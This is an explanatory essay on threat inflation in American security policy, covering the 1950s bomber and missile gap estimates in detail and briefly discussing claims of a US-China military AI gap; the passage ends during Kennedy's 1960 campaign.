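# Threat inflation from the missile gap to claims of a US-China military AI gap

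## What is threat inflation, and what does a claimed "gap" assert?

Threat inflation is the practice of presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. Scholars of foreign policy have applied the term mostly to the United States. Two of the standard cases date from the 1950s, when Americans overestimated first the Soviet Union's bombers and then its missiles, and armed themselves partly in response. Another is the George W. Bush administration's argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Since 2017, officials, commissions and company executives have warned that the United States is losing a military race with China in artificial intelligence (AI), and critics have compared these warnings to the missile gap claims. The resemblance proves little by itself, because a warning can resemble a false one from the 1950s and still be true.

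### Inflation, honest error and deception

The definition does not depend on whether a warning later came true. Neither does the one in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, edited by the political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer. That collection defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

The American atomic bomb project shows that a fear can be wrong without being inflated. Most of the scientists who pressed for the bomb did so because they thought Germany was building one. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because German physicists expected to need three or four years. The scientists in America had little intelligence about this, and the article accepts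 that they were right to go ahead in 1942.

By contrast, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004) found in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that virtually none of the administration's claims about Iraqi weapons and terrorist links held up. The information needed to debunk nearly all of them was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. If soldiers had happened to find a forgotten weapons plant in 2003, the claims would have looked better, but the prewar evidence for them would have been no stronger.

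A rival may also trick analysts into overestimating its strength. If it parades dummy missiles and another country's analysts count them in good faith, the rival caused the error and nobody in that country has inflated the threat. But an official who keeps citing the full count after specialists report their doubts about the dummies is inflating it.

Some writers make the speaker's honesty part of the definition. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for appeals to fear by people who believe the danger is massive, but concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended. A definition based on evidence avoids having to judge intent, but it groups people who lie about a threat with those who sincerely overstate it. The difference between them matters for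 assigning blame, but much less for deciding whether to buy a weapon.

### Five assertions in one claim

A gap claim is a public claim that a rival leads, or will soon lead, in a named military capability. It contains at least five separate assertions.

Take an invented case. The defence minister of a small coastal state tells parliament that the neighbour across the strait has 200 uncrewed minelaying boats and will have 1,000 in five years, against 40 of our own; that whoever has more of these boats will control the strait; and that the navy must therefore triple its order and skip the sea trials. Here is what the minister has asserted, and how each part could be wrong:

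1. The rival's present level. Photographs may show 200 hulls at the quay, of which only 60 carry navigation software that works.
2. The rival's future level. The figure of 1,000 may assume that the shipyard repeats its best month sixty times running.
3. One's own level. The figure of 40 may leave out 150 crewed minelayers that do the same job.
4. The military importance of the measure. Minelayers do not fight one another. Control of the strait may depend on minesweepers, which the minister has not mentioned.
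5. The remedy. More minelayers will not clear a single mine, and a rival's lead is no reason to think that untested boats will work.

One part of the claim can be wrong while the others are right. If the neighbour has only 60 working boats, that is still more than 40, and the strait may well be in danger. The proposed remedy can also be bad even if the count is correct.

In debates, people move from one assertion to another without noticing. In a survey for Perry World House's *How Emerging Technologies Are Rewiring the Global Order* (2019), more than two thirds of 22 experts thought China would overtake the United States in AI research and development. That is a forecast, and "overtake" implies that China was behind when they answered. People also misjudge their own side's position. According to Lawfare's *The Strategic Value of Threat Deflation*, the United States and its partners shattered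 Iraq's military and economic power during the 1990s, yet American leaders watched their coalition fray and feared they were "losing the peace".

The importance of the measure probably gets the least scrutiny. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, officials planning to sit out a nuclear war underground worry that the Soviets will have better mine shafts. Christopher Mouton, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, alluded to that scene in the title of *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), which lists the gaps with China that then worried Americans: hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, AI, subversion, cobalt and "agility". Mouton does not dismiss these gaps, but he objects that people treat every difference as a mortal weakness before asking which ones affect national security.

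### When the remedy makes things worse

Whether a rival is strong is a separate question from whether arming is the right response. The standard treatment of the second question is *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), by the political scientist Charles Glaser. Earlier work was split between the view that arms races make states less secure, because each side's precautions alarm the other, and the view that arms add to security by deterring attack. Glaser does not explicitly join either camp, as the Austrian Ministry of Defence's digest of the paper notes. He asks whether a build-up is the best way for a particular state to protect itself in its particular surroundings. If it is, the state should arm, even at the risk of provoking a war. A build-up that fits the surroundings badly, which Glaser calls suboptimal, lowers the state's own security and makes war needlessly likely.

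Suboptimal arming and threat inflation often go together, but either can occur alone. Every number in the minister's speech could be right, and the arming would still be suboptimal if the navy tripled its order, the neighbour did the same, and the strait ended up with far more mines and no more minesweepers. A minister might also exaggerate the neighbour's fleet to buy minesweepers that the country needed anyway.

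### Where inflation comes from

Outsiders can seldom check an official's claim about a rival's weapons, because the rival hides them and the outsiders' own government hides much of what it knows about them. The official can also choose what to release. Kaufmann describes the Bush administration publicising the intelligence analyses that suited it and suppressing those that did not. The presidency's authority in foreign affairs gave the administration's version an advantage over independent critics, however good their evidence was.

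Worst-case planning has a legitimate purpose. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues for it because policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind past upheavals, yet mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. The problem arises when someone combines several worst cases and presents the result as a forecast. If an analyst has to estimate five independent unknowns, they might pick a value for each that is so bad that the truth has only a one-in-ten chance of being as bad or worse. Each choice looks prudent, but the chance that the truth is that bad on all five is one in 100,000.

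Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival will decide as one's own side would. An admiral who would build uncrewed boats as fast as the shipyards allowed may assume that a rival navy plans to do the same, when it prefers submarines or lacks the money. The same mistake can hide a threat if the rival wants something the admiral would not have bothered to build.

Budgets also encourage threat inflation, because an armed service that wants a missile and a firm that wants to build it both benefit when the rival looks strong. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes American threat inflation largely to the way an expansive foreign policy benefits a few groups, which organise and promote themselves by inflating threats, while the costs are spread so thinly across everyone else that hardly anyone organises against it. Rosenberg notes that officials, too, are blamed more for understating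 a danger than for overstating it. In AI, the interested parties include technology companies, which have used the race with China to argue for policies ranging from export controls to lighter regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These claims may still be true, even though the people making them stand to benefit.

Candidates usually benefit from raising alarm. In 2020, Donald Trump and Joe Biden each called the other weak on China. But Rosenberg recalls that naming Russia as America's main geopolitical threat hurt Mitt Romney in 2012, when most people would have named terrorism. Mueller (2018) argues more generally that the public chooses which warnings to believe. Americans believed warnings about terrorism and ignored those about genetically modified food.

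A politician who alarms the public about a threat may not be able to calm it later. In 1947 President Harry Truman described communism as a global danger to win aid for Greece and Turkey. Republicans then used the same logic to demand aid for the Nationalists in China's civil war. In 1948 Truman approved aid to the Nationalists, though he had warned that it would be "pouring money down a rat hole".

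Threat inflation may also have a psychological source. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in China and the United States in which a sense of power made respondents think more intuitively and see more threat, contrary to the expectation that weak states are the fearful ones. A reanalysis of a 2020 survey of Russian elites found the same pattern: those who felt that Russia was rising were more likely to see Ukraine and NATO as threatening. Survey responses don't show how states set defence budgets, but these results undercut the assumption that if a country as strong as the United States feels afraid, it must have good reason.

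Scholars disagree about how much each source of threat inflation matters. Thrall and Cramer's volume compares four competing kinds of explanation: realism, which starts from the balance of power between states; domestic politics; psychology; and constructivism, which looks at how shared ideas shape what people regard as a threat. Even on Iraq, Krebs and Kaufmann gave competing accounts of the role of public debate in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005).

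### Can anyone recognise it without hindsight?

Kaufmann thinks so, and offers four signs that distinguish inflation from what he calls "ordinary conservatism" in judging a danger. The claim may go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. The speaker may assume the worst case on a series of largely unrelated factual questions. The speaker may hold reassuring intelligence to a stricter standard than alarming intelligence. Or the reasoning may be circular, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

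None of these depends on what later turned out to be true. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their agreed written assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that Saddam was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Officials continued to describe him as a man who would run almost any risk to do so, and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch that autumn.

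Still, Kaufmann was writing in 2004 and could draw on information that had come out since the war. It's also not clear who counts as a disinterested expert. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, argued in a 2002 book that Saddam was unusually reckless, and at least ten members of Congress cited him in explaining their support for the war. Kaufmann finds Pollack's evidence weak, but anyone trying to establish the range of expert opinion in 2002 would have included Pollack. Double standards are also hard to detect, because outsiders rarely see the intelligence that officials rejected. Circular reasoning and a habit of always assuming the worst case are easier to detect because they show up in public speeches. So threat inflation can be identified without hindsight, but the strongest verdict will often be that a claim is unsupported so far.

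### Why software is harder to count than bombers

Military AI means armed forces' use of machines for tasks that people used to believe required human intelligence, following the definition in political scientist Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). It ranges from decision support, such as software that sorts sensor data or suggests options to a commander, to autonomous weapons that engage targets without human control. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics describes both uses in Ukraine, including drones that can finish an attack by themselves.

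Military AI is harder to measure than a bomber fleet. Bombers need factories and runways, and analysts can count them in photographs. Two drones that look identical may have software with completely different capabilities. An army can copy a good program onto a thousand machines overnight, but the program can fail on all of them when the weather or camouflage differs from its training data. A film of a successful test shows one success, in conditions the maker chose, perhaps with a human operator out of frame.

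Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, considered the effects of faked AI progress in "The AI That Wasn't There", an essay in Perry World House's *2019 Global Order Colloquium Thought Pieces* (2020). In a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes, she argued that a state can fake such progress fairly easily, and that other states may then spend heavily trying to match something that perhaps nobody can build. She thought the appearance of prowess could matter as much as actual prowess. She also saw a fake-it-until-you-make-it habit in Silicon Valley and particularly among Chinese companies, and wanted governments to learn to detect "inflated or faked claims" for themselves.

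AI could do far less when Cummings was writing than it can now, and some of what looked unachievable in 2019 no longer does. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does, and "trust gaps" that can come later, when it works better than people think. An analyst who discounts every boast will struggle to notice a trust gap. The meaning of "AI" also changes, because people tend to stop calling a task AI once computers can do it, so a Chinese lead "in AI" may refer to different things in two reports published a few years apart.

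Anyone can check some of this by comparing a model that a Chinese company has released to the public with an American one on the same problems. Such a test can't show whether an army has built the model into a weapon, or whether the weapon would work against an enemy who was trying to fool it.

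## Why did American estimates show a Soviet lead in bombers?

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had hundreds of medium bombers, but they could reach most American cities only on one-way missions. Two new four-engine bombers, known by the Western code names Bison and Bear, seemed likely to remove that limit. The Bison was a jet that looked comparable to the American B-52, and the Bear was a slower turboprop with a longer range. The "bomber gap" was the claim that the Soviets had more B-52-class bombers than the United States and would soon have the stronger strategic air force. The claim grew out of sightings of about ten aircraft over Moscow in 1955.

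### From ten aircraft to 800

Before the spring of 1955, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to introduce the Bison bomber slowly. One had appeared at the 1954 May Day parade. The analysts thought series production would begin in the third quarter of 1955 and only 50 would be in service by mid-1957, according to the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council. Then observers watching rehearsals for the 1955 parade saw as many as ten Bisons flying in formation. On 27 April, the briefing reported that the Soviet program was "substantially more advanced" than analysts had estimated.

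According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, apparently the same ten bombers flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, so spectators thought there were at least 20. Analysts then allowed for the usual share of bombers under repair and inferred a fleet of up to 40. In July the Soviets also showed three Bears at Tushino airfield, and these too seemed to be in series production.

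Accounts of the flypast differ. The CIA volume places it at Aviation Day, but on the next page attributes the shock to the May Day display. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), ten Bears and Bisons made six passes in July, so they looked like 60 aircraft. Another common version puts the apparent total at 28.

Whatever happened over the reviewing stand probably matters less than its fame suggests. The ten aircraft at the rehearsals were real, and they had already alarmed Washington. In the CIA's version, the trick only doubled the count, and the Soviets soon had that many aircraft anyway. On 26 April 1956 observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), the intelligence agencies ruled out a hoax in that sighting. An estimate of 40 Bisons at the start of 1956 was too high, but perhaps by no more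 than a year's production.

The large error came when analysts inferred a production rate from the existing fleet and used it to project the future fleet. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (CIA, March 1956) put the Soviet fleet at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in January 1956. It projected that Soviet factories would produce about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, enough to put 400 and 300, respectively, into operational units. That would have required building roughly sixteen Bisons a month for three and a half years. In January 1957, the Army's intelligence chief put the observed rate at two or three a month.

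The agencies got the higher rate mostly by reasoning about what Soviet leaders must want. They admitted in the March estimate that they "lack sufficient intelligence to estimate with a confidence that satisfies us" how large a bomber force Moscow was planning. They assumed that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike the United States. Since the agencies expected that missiles would not be ready in quantity before 1960, they concluded that the Soviets would have to rely on bombers and would build a great many of them.

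That argument was sensible but wrong, because the Soviets never showed the interest in heavy bombers that it required. They apparently thought the Bison unsatisfactory, and by the late 1950s at the latest they had decided to concentrate on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The agencies had listed an early switch to missiles among the developments that might upset their forecast. But in what looks a good deal like mirror-imaging, they had also assumed that Soviet designers would follow the American sequence, from a copy of the B-29 to something like the B-36 and then something like the B-52.

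By May 1957, American intelligence agencies were basing their forecast of the Soviet bomber fleet mainly on general arguments about Soviet needs. In a study of deception that month, they concluded that an error in their count of current bombers would only slightly affect their forecast for 1960. They thought a deliberate Soviet hoax unlikely, but wrote that "the possibility of self-deception cannot be ruled out."

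The forecasts made before the 1955 displays were more accurate than the ones that replaced them. Analysts had forecast 50 Bisons by mid-1957, and the CIA later found 35 to 45 in operational units. A 1954 estimate projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, and the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Analysts correctly concluded from the displays that production had begun earlier than they expected, but they also took this as a sign that it would be much faster.

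### What the Air Force told the Senate

On 16 April 1956 a Senate subcommittee opened hearings on American airpower. Its chairman, Stuart Symington, was a Missouri Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reprints the conclusions the subcommittee reached after hearing 100 witnesses. It found that the Soviets had more jet heavy bombers in operational units than the United States and were building them faster. The subcommittee expected the Soviet long-range air force to be stronger than the American one by 1958–60 if American plans did not change. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, gave the same dates and told the senators that a stronger Soviet Union might feel it should attack.

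The Air Force's chief of staff wanted six more wings of bombers, about 300 B-52s, and the request had been with the Joint Chiefs of Staff for months. The three services said they would need about $48 billion for fiscal 1958, including $23 billion for the Air Force, but the administration was trying to hold defence spending to about $35 billion.

The officers were not necessarily making up their forecast. When they testified, no one had yet examined a spy-plane photograph of a Soviet bomber base, and the secret estimate of March 1956 projected 700 Soviet heavy bombers in units by mid-1959. But the agencies also wrote in that estimate that they could not say "with confidence" that the Soviets would have such a force. The subcommittee's published findings contain no such reservation.

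According to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992), the Air Force also claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons. The agreed March estimate, which the Air Force's own director of intelligence had endorsed, put the number at about 40.

The alarm also came from comparing jet heavy bombers rather than whole bomber forces. The senators found that the United States had "several times as many medium jet bombers as the Soviet", and American medium bombers, unlike Soviet ones, had overseas bases within range of their targets. The subcommittee worried that those bases were deteriorating, but conceded that the United States still had a strong striking force. The Soviets had many more light jet bombers, but those could only attack targets within about 700 miles of their bases.

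### What the U-2 photographed

The U-2 was a CIA reconnaissance aircraft that flew above 69,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could reach. Between 4 and 10 July 1956, U-2s made five flights over the Soviet Union. The CIA's photo interpreters worked on the film until the end of August. The pictures covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed no Bisons at any of them.

According to a widely repeated account, the U-2 flights raised the estimate. In this version, a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July. Analysts didn't realise that the picture showed the whole fleet, and multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases to produce their enormous forecasts.

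Documents from the time rule out the U-2 photographs as the origin of the forecasts. The agencies had predicted 700 heavy bombers in March 1956, four months before the first U-2 crossed the Soviet border. They issued their next major estimate, NIE 11-4-56, on 2 August, while interpreters were still studying the photographs. The count of existing Bisons did not jump afterwards either. The agencies believed that the Soviets had about 27 home bases for long-range bombers, so assuming 30 Bisons at each would have given about 800 already in service. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) put the number at 40 in January 1957. In the May 1957 study of deception, the agencies wrote that the latest evidence had caused them to reduce their previous figures.

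The CIA's history is right that the photographs pointed to a smaller Soviet bomber force, but it goes too far in saying that they allowed the interpreters to write "finis" to the controversy over its size. The photographs covered only nine bases, about a third of the total, and observers had seen 22 Bisons in April. They were strong evidence against a fleet of 100, and the White House used them to turn down the Air Force's request for more B-52s. But photographs taken in 1956 could not show how many bombers Soviet factories would build by 1960. In January 1957 the agencies were still forecasting 500 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1960.

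### How the forecasts came down

The Army's intelligence chief dissented from the January 1957 forecast in a footnote to the NIE, basing his objection mostly on production figures. To get from 40 Bisons to 500 by mid-1960, the Soviets would have to add more than ten a month, and they were building two or three. They would soon have to switch factories from other aircraft to Bisons. They would also need about 350 tankers to refuel a force of 500 Bisons in flight, and the agencies knew of no tanker production. The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons, with the lower figure based roughly on the existing production rate.

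The Army was competing with the Air Force for the same limited budget, so it had its own reasons to doubt the forecast of Soviet bombers, but its arithmetic was right. The State Department, the Navy and the Joint Staff did not join its dissent on the numbers, but they and the Army asked for a paragraph warning that the forecast might be too high. A similar warning had been part of the agreed text in March 1956, but this one appeared only as a footnote.

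NIE 11-4-56 had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957. By May, the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of NIEs, believed that there were only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The board acknowledged in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) that the Soviet program had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that the estimate of 800 heavy bombers for mid-1960 was in doubt.

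The board nevertheless advised against correcting the estimate immediately. The counts were minimums because they were based on observed deliveries, and there were inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last increasing. The board also did not want to revise the bomber figures separately from those for missiles and submarines, so it proposed starting early on that year's full estimate instead. These were reasonable concerns, but they left in force a forecast that its own drafters doubted for another six months, until the agencies issued the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957) on 12 November.

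The later figures come from the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, an Army officer on the White House staff, compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates.

| Date of forecast | Soviet heavy bombers expected in mid-1960 |
|---|---|
| January 1957 | 800 |
| January 1957, Army dissent | 420 to 800 |
| November 1957 | 400 to 600, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100 to 200, including tankers |

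The services disagreed about the November 1957 figures. The Army and the Joint Staff thought they were too high, the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range, and the Air Force held that they should count only bombers, with any tankers added on top. A year later the agencies concluded that the Soviets had probably given up on a rapid build-up with their existing heavy bombers.

In a 1962 reassessment, the CIA estimated that the Soviets had 170 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers, about a quarter of the number the agencies had once expected them to have by 1960. The new estimate may still have been a little high, since it included 100 to 120 Bisons, more than the Soviets ever built.

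### Why the public argument continued

In July 1956 Eisenhower ordered that nobody mention the U-2 project outside the executive branch, or inside it to anyone who did not need to know. Soviet radar had tracked the aircraft, and on 10 July the Soviets delivered a protest note that gave details of the first two routes but misidentified the plane as a twin-engine bomber. Eisenhower halted the flights that day. He worried that the American public would be shocked to learn that the United States had violated international law, and he told CIA director Allen Dulles that a loss of public confidence at home would be a different matter from Soviet protests.

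In November 1956 the CIA began giving out lower figures for Bison production without saying where they came from. The change came a few months after alarming testimony and in the middle of a budget fight. Some members of Congress who had never heard of the U-2 suspected that the earlier figures had been inflated to win money for the Air Force. Others suspected that the White House had ordered the new ones to hold spending down. Both suspicions were reasonable, because the U-2 was secret and officials who knew about it could not explain the change.

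The secrecy also affected the estimates. The CIA's security office cleared people to see U-2 photographs according to their jobs, kept the pictures in a locked room and would not allow the information into CIA publications. Many of the agency's analysts therefore never saw evidence that would have helped them, which may partly explain why the January 1957 forecast was still so high. Even those with clearance had few new pictures, because Eisenhower allowed only limited flights after July.

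In February 1957, Air Force Magazine reprinted the finding by Symington's subcommittee that the Soviets had more jet heavy bombers than the United States. The CIA had by then been circulating lower figures for the Soviet force for three months. The magazine also reprinted a recommendation that the subcommittee said perhaps deserved special attention, which was that the American people be "given more of the truth" about their strength relative to the Communists.

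## How did the missile gap arise, and how was it disproved?

While American intelligence agencies were cutting their forecasts of Soviet bombers, they began to forecast a large Soviet missile force. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The "missile gap" was the claim that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate. In early 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have at least 140 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

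### Five hundred missiles from four launches

By December 1957 the agencies knew of four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. Two had put satellites into orbit, and the other two might have been missile tests. In the CIA's special estimate *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies concluded that the Soviets would probably have their first ten or so prototype missiles in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could then have 100 missiles one year later, and 500 "about two or at most three years" after the first ten. On that schedule, they could have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

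The analysts had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build 500 missiles. They wanted to know whether the Soviet economy could support a large program, so they estimated the cost of a hypothetical one, with 500 missiles at 50 launching sites, at $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion. They wrote that they had selected the figures "arbitrarily". They found that the Soviets could afford the program and included the number in their conclusions. They also circulated the conclusions without the discussion behind them. The first conclusion was that the Soviets would seek a "substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote in the conclusions defined a "substantial operational capability" as 500 missiles. Anyone who combined the two would have mistaken the hypothetical program for a forecast.

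The agencies thought Soviet ICBM tests would build up to three or four a month. They had some reason to expect this pace, because the Soviets had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles from an older range, Kapustin Yar, since mid-1953, including 22 in August 1957 alone. The Joint Staff's intelligence officer was more cautious, believing that the first two launches from Tyuratam had been rehearsals for the satellites and that the real ICBM tests had not begun.

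Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan gives a less innocent origin for the number. He argues that when the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. In his account, Sputnik then let everyone keep assuming that the Soviets were racing to be able to destroy the United States. He is probably right about the assumption, but the substitution was less neat than he suggests, because in November 1957 the agencies were still forecasting hundreds of heavy bombers as well.

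That same month a committee of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report warning that American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack. According to Kaplan, the members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts. RAND's strategists thought the vulnerability of the bombers mattered more than the number of missiles on each side, and they tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles, which seemed like low numbers. But after 1958 they received estimates only from the Air Force, and nobody told them when other agencies began predicting only 50 missiles.

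### Symington's arithmetic

In July 1958 CIA director Allen Dulles told Senator Symington that the Soviets had launched six ICBMs, four of which had reached the target area. Symington returned in August with his former assistant Thomas Lanphier, who now worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile. They told Dulles that the real number was much higher. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* cited two intelligence sources, one reporting about 80 long-range firings since the start of 1957 and the other about 55.

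Symington had spotted a real inconsistency. The United States expected to have test-fired about 100 missiles by the time it had 64 Atlases in service, so he did not see how the Soviets could go from six tests to 500 working missiles in two or three years. He concluded that they must have run more tests. He could also have concluded, correctly, that they would not have 500 missiles. An interagency committee looked for the extra tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles, which an American radar in Turkey could also track. The committee's chairman told Symington this in mid-August, about two weeks before Symington wrote to the president.

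The senator could make his case without the extra tests. The CIA estimated that the Soviets might have 500 ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The United States planned to have 24 in 1960 and 120 to 130 in 1962. But he was comparing what the Soviets could build with what the Pentagon planned to build. A fair comparison would have been between the two countries' capacities or between their plans, though nobody knew the Soviet plans.

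Eisenhower told Symington that his sources could not know everything senior intelligence officials knew. The president had already asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him less inclined to believe in a missile gap.

### Fewer tests and bigger boasts

In November 1958, a panel of missile experts advising the CIA expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By late August 1959, the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped considering it a crash program.

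In February 1959, during a campaign to force a settlement over Berlin, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June, two of the CIA's leading missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, accepted this as fact. They had some reason to, because the earlier Soviet announcements of the first ICBM test and of Sputnik had been true.

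US intelligence agencies then used the boast in their calculations. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they assumed that series production had begun in early 1959. A single large factory might have reached a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960, which would have given the operational force 125 to 200 missiles by mid-1961. The agencies had not found the factory, but they thought it was probably in the city of Kuybyshev.

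### The estimate of February 1960

The agencies agreed their next major forecast on 9 February 1960, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They now expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. Besides using new evidence, they now counted only missiles on launchers, because a missile in a warehouse could not take part in a first strike, and they estimated what the Soviets probably would build instead of what they could build. Part of the fall from 500 came from the change in counting, because in 1957 the analysts had assumed only about 250 launchers for their 500 missiles.

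The Army and Navy favoured the bottom of the range, about 140. The Air Force estimated 185. Its figures for later years rose much faster than the others', to 880 by mid-1964, because its intelligence chief believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority". All the agencies thought a total above 200 in mid-1961 was unlikely.

The agencies openly explained how they had reached these numbers. Their critical judgement was about Soviet goals, and they based it partly on calculations of how many missiles Soviet planners would need. For example, the Soviets would have needed 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging the American bomber bases in mid-1961. The agencies saw no sign of the crash program this would have required, so they assumed the Soviets wanted a smaller force, large enough to deter the United States and to strike first if war seemed imminent.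 This method invited mirror-imaging, because American analysts were choosing the targets and the acceptable risks on behalf of Soviet generals. When they repeated the exercise in 1961, they acknowledged using American criteria.

The change of method looked like a trick to the administration's opponents. In 1959 the secretary of defence had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, because the agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to do. Senator Lyndon Johnson's committees spent a long day asking Dulles why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that he had better evidence about the Soviet missile programme. This was true of the missile tests, but he could not point to a single deployed missile.

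### Reasoning without launch sites

Howard Stoertz, who worked on the Soviet estimates in the 1950s and later ran the CIA's photo-analysis service, wrote a review of the affair in November 1968. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes the talking paper that went with it. He explained that the agencies could observe Soviet tests well but could not get evidence on production or watch the huge areas where the Soviets might have put missiles. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". They assumed a large and steady build-up because the Soviets seemed able to build ICBMs quickly and had every reason to want them.

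Other developments suggested that the Soviets were building up long-range missiles. They had cut back their bombers, presumably to concentrate on missiles, and had made good progress with shorter-range ones. Khrushchev was also reducing the army, which analysts saw as the first step in an all-out drive for long-range weapons, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

Analysts knew how weak the evidence was. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note saying the evidence on Soviet ICBM deployment was so fragmentary that "we would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. The analysts gave numbers because the missile was the greatest threat to the country and military planners had to assume something.

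By April 1960 an interagency group had assessed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four others as possible. Proctor and Inlow had meanwhile learned from American contractors how much work a missile base involved. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, as well as many factories. Even in a closed country, an effort on that scale should have left traces. The failure to find any was therefore good evidence against 500 missiles, but much weaker evidence against 50, which would have been easier to hide.

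The Air Force argued that the searchers were simply missing the sites. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, even gave briefings on ICBMs that the Soviets had supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Aerial photographs could not disprove this, because a monastery with a missile hidden inside would look ordinary from the air.

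On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph several places, including the suspected launch site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, where the Soviets were in fact installing their first ICBMs. The flight might have shortened the argument over the missile gap, but the Soviets shot the plane down and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Eisenhower then ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

The agencies reviewed all the evidence again for the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960, but could not agree on a forecast. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the rival forecasts for mid-1961 as 50 missiles from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force.

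The Army and Navy had lowered their estimate from about 140 in six months, and were much closer to the truth than anyone else. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously. As in the bomber dispute, both services were competing with the Air Force for money, which gave them a motive to keep the figure low. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. These were fair reasons to doubt the low figure, but not evidence that it was wrong.

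### What Kennedy knew

Senator John F. Kennedy had warned of a missile gap since 1958, and he made it one of his main charges against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. In the televised debates he said the Soviets had made a breakthrough in missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*. His defenders have said he had no access to the secret intelligence, but Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy received an intelligence briefing in July 1960 that covered Soviet missiles. Some writers infer that he knew the gap was false and kept citing it.

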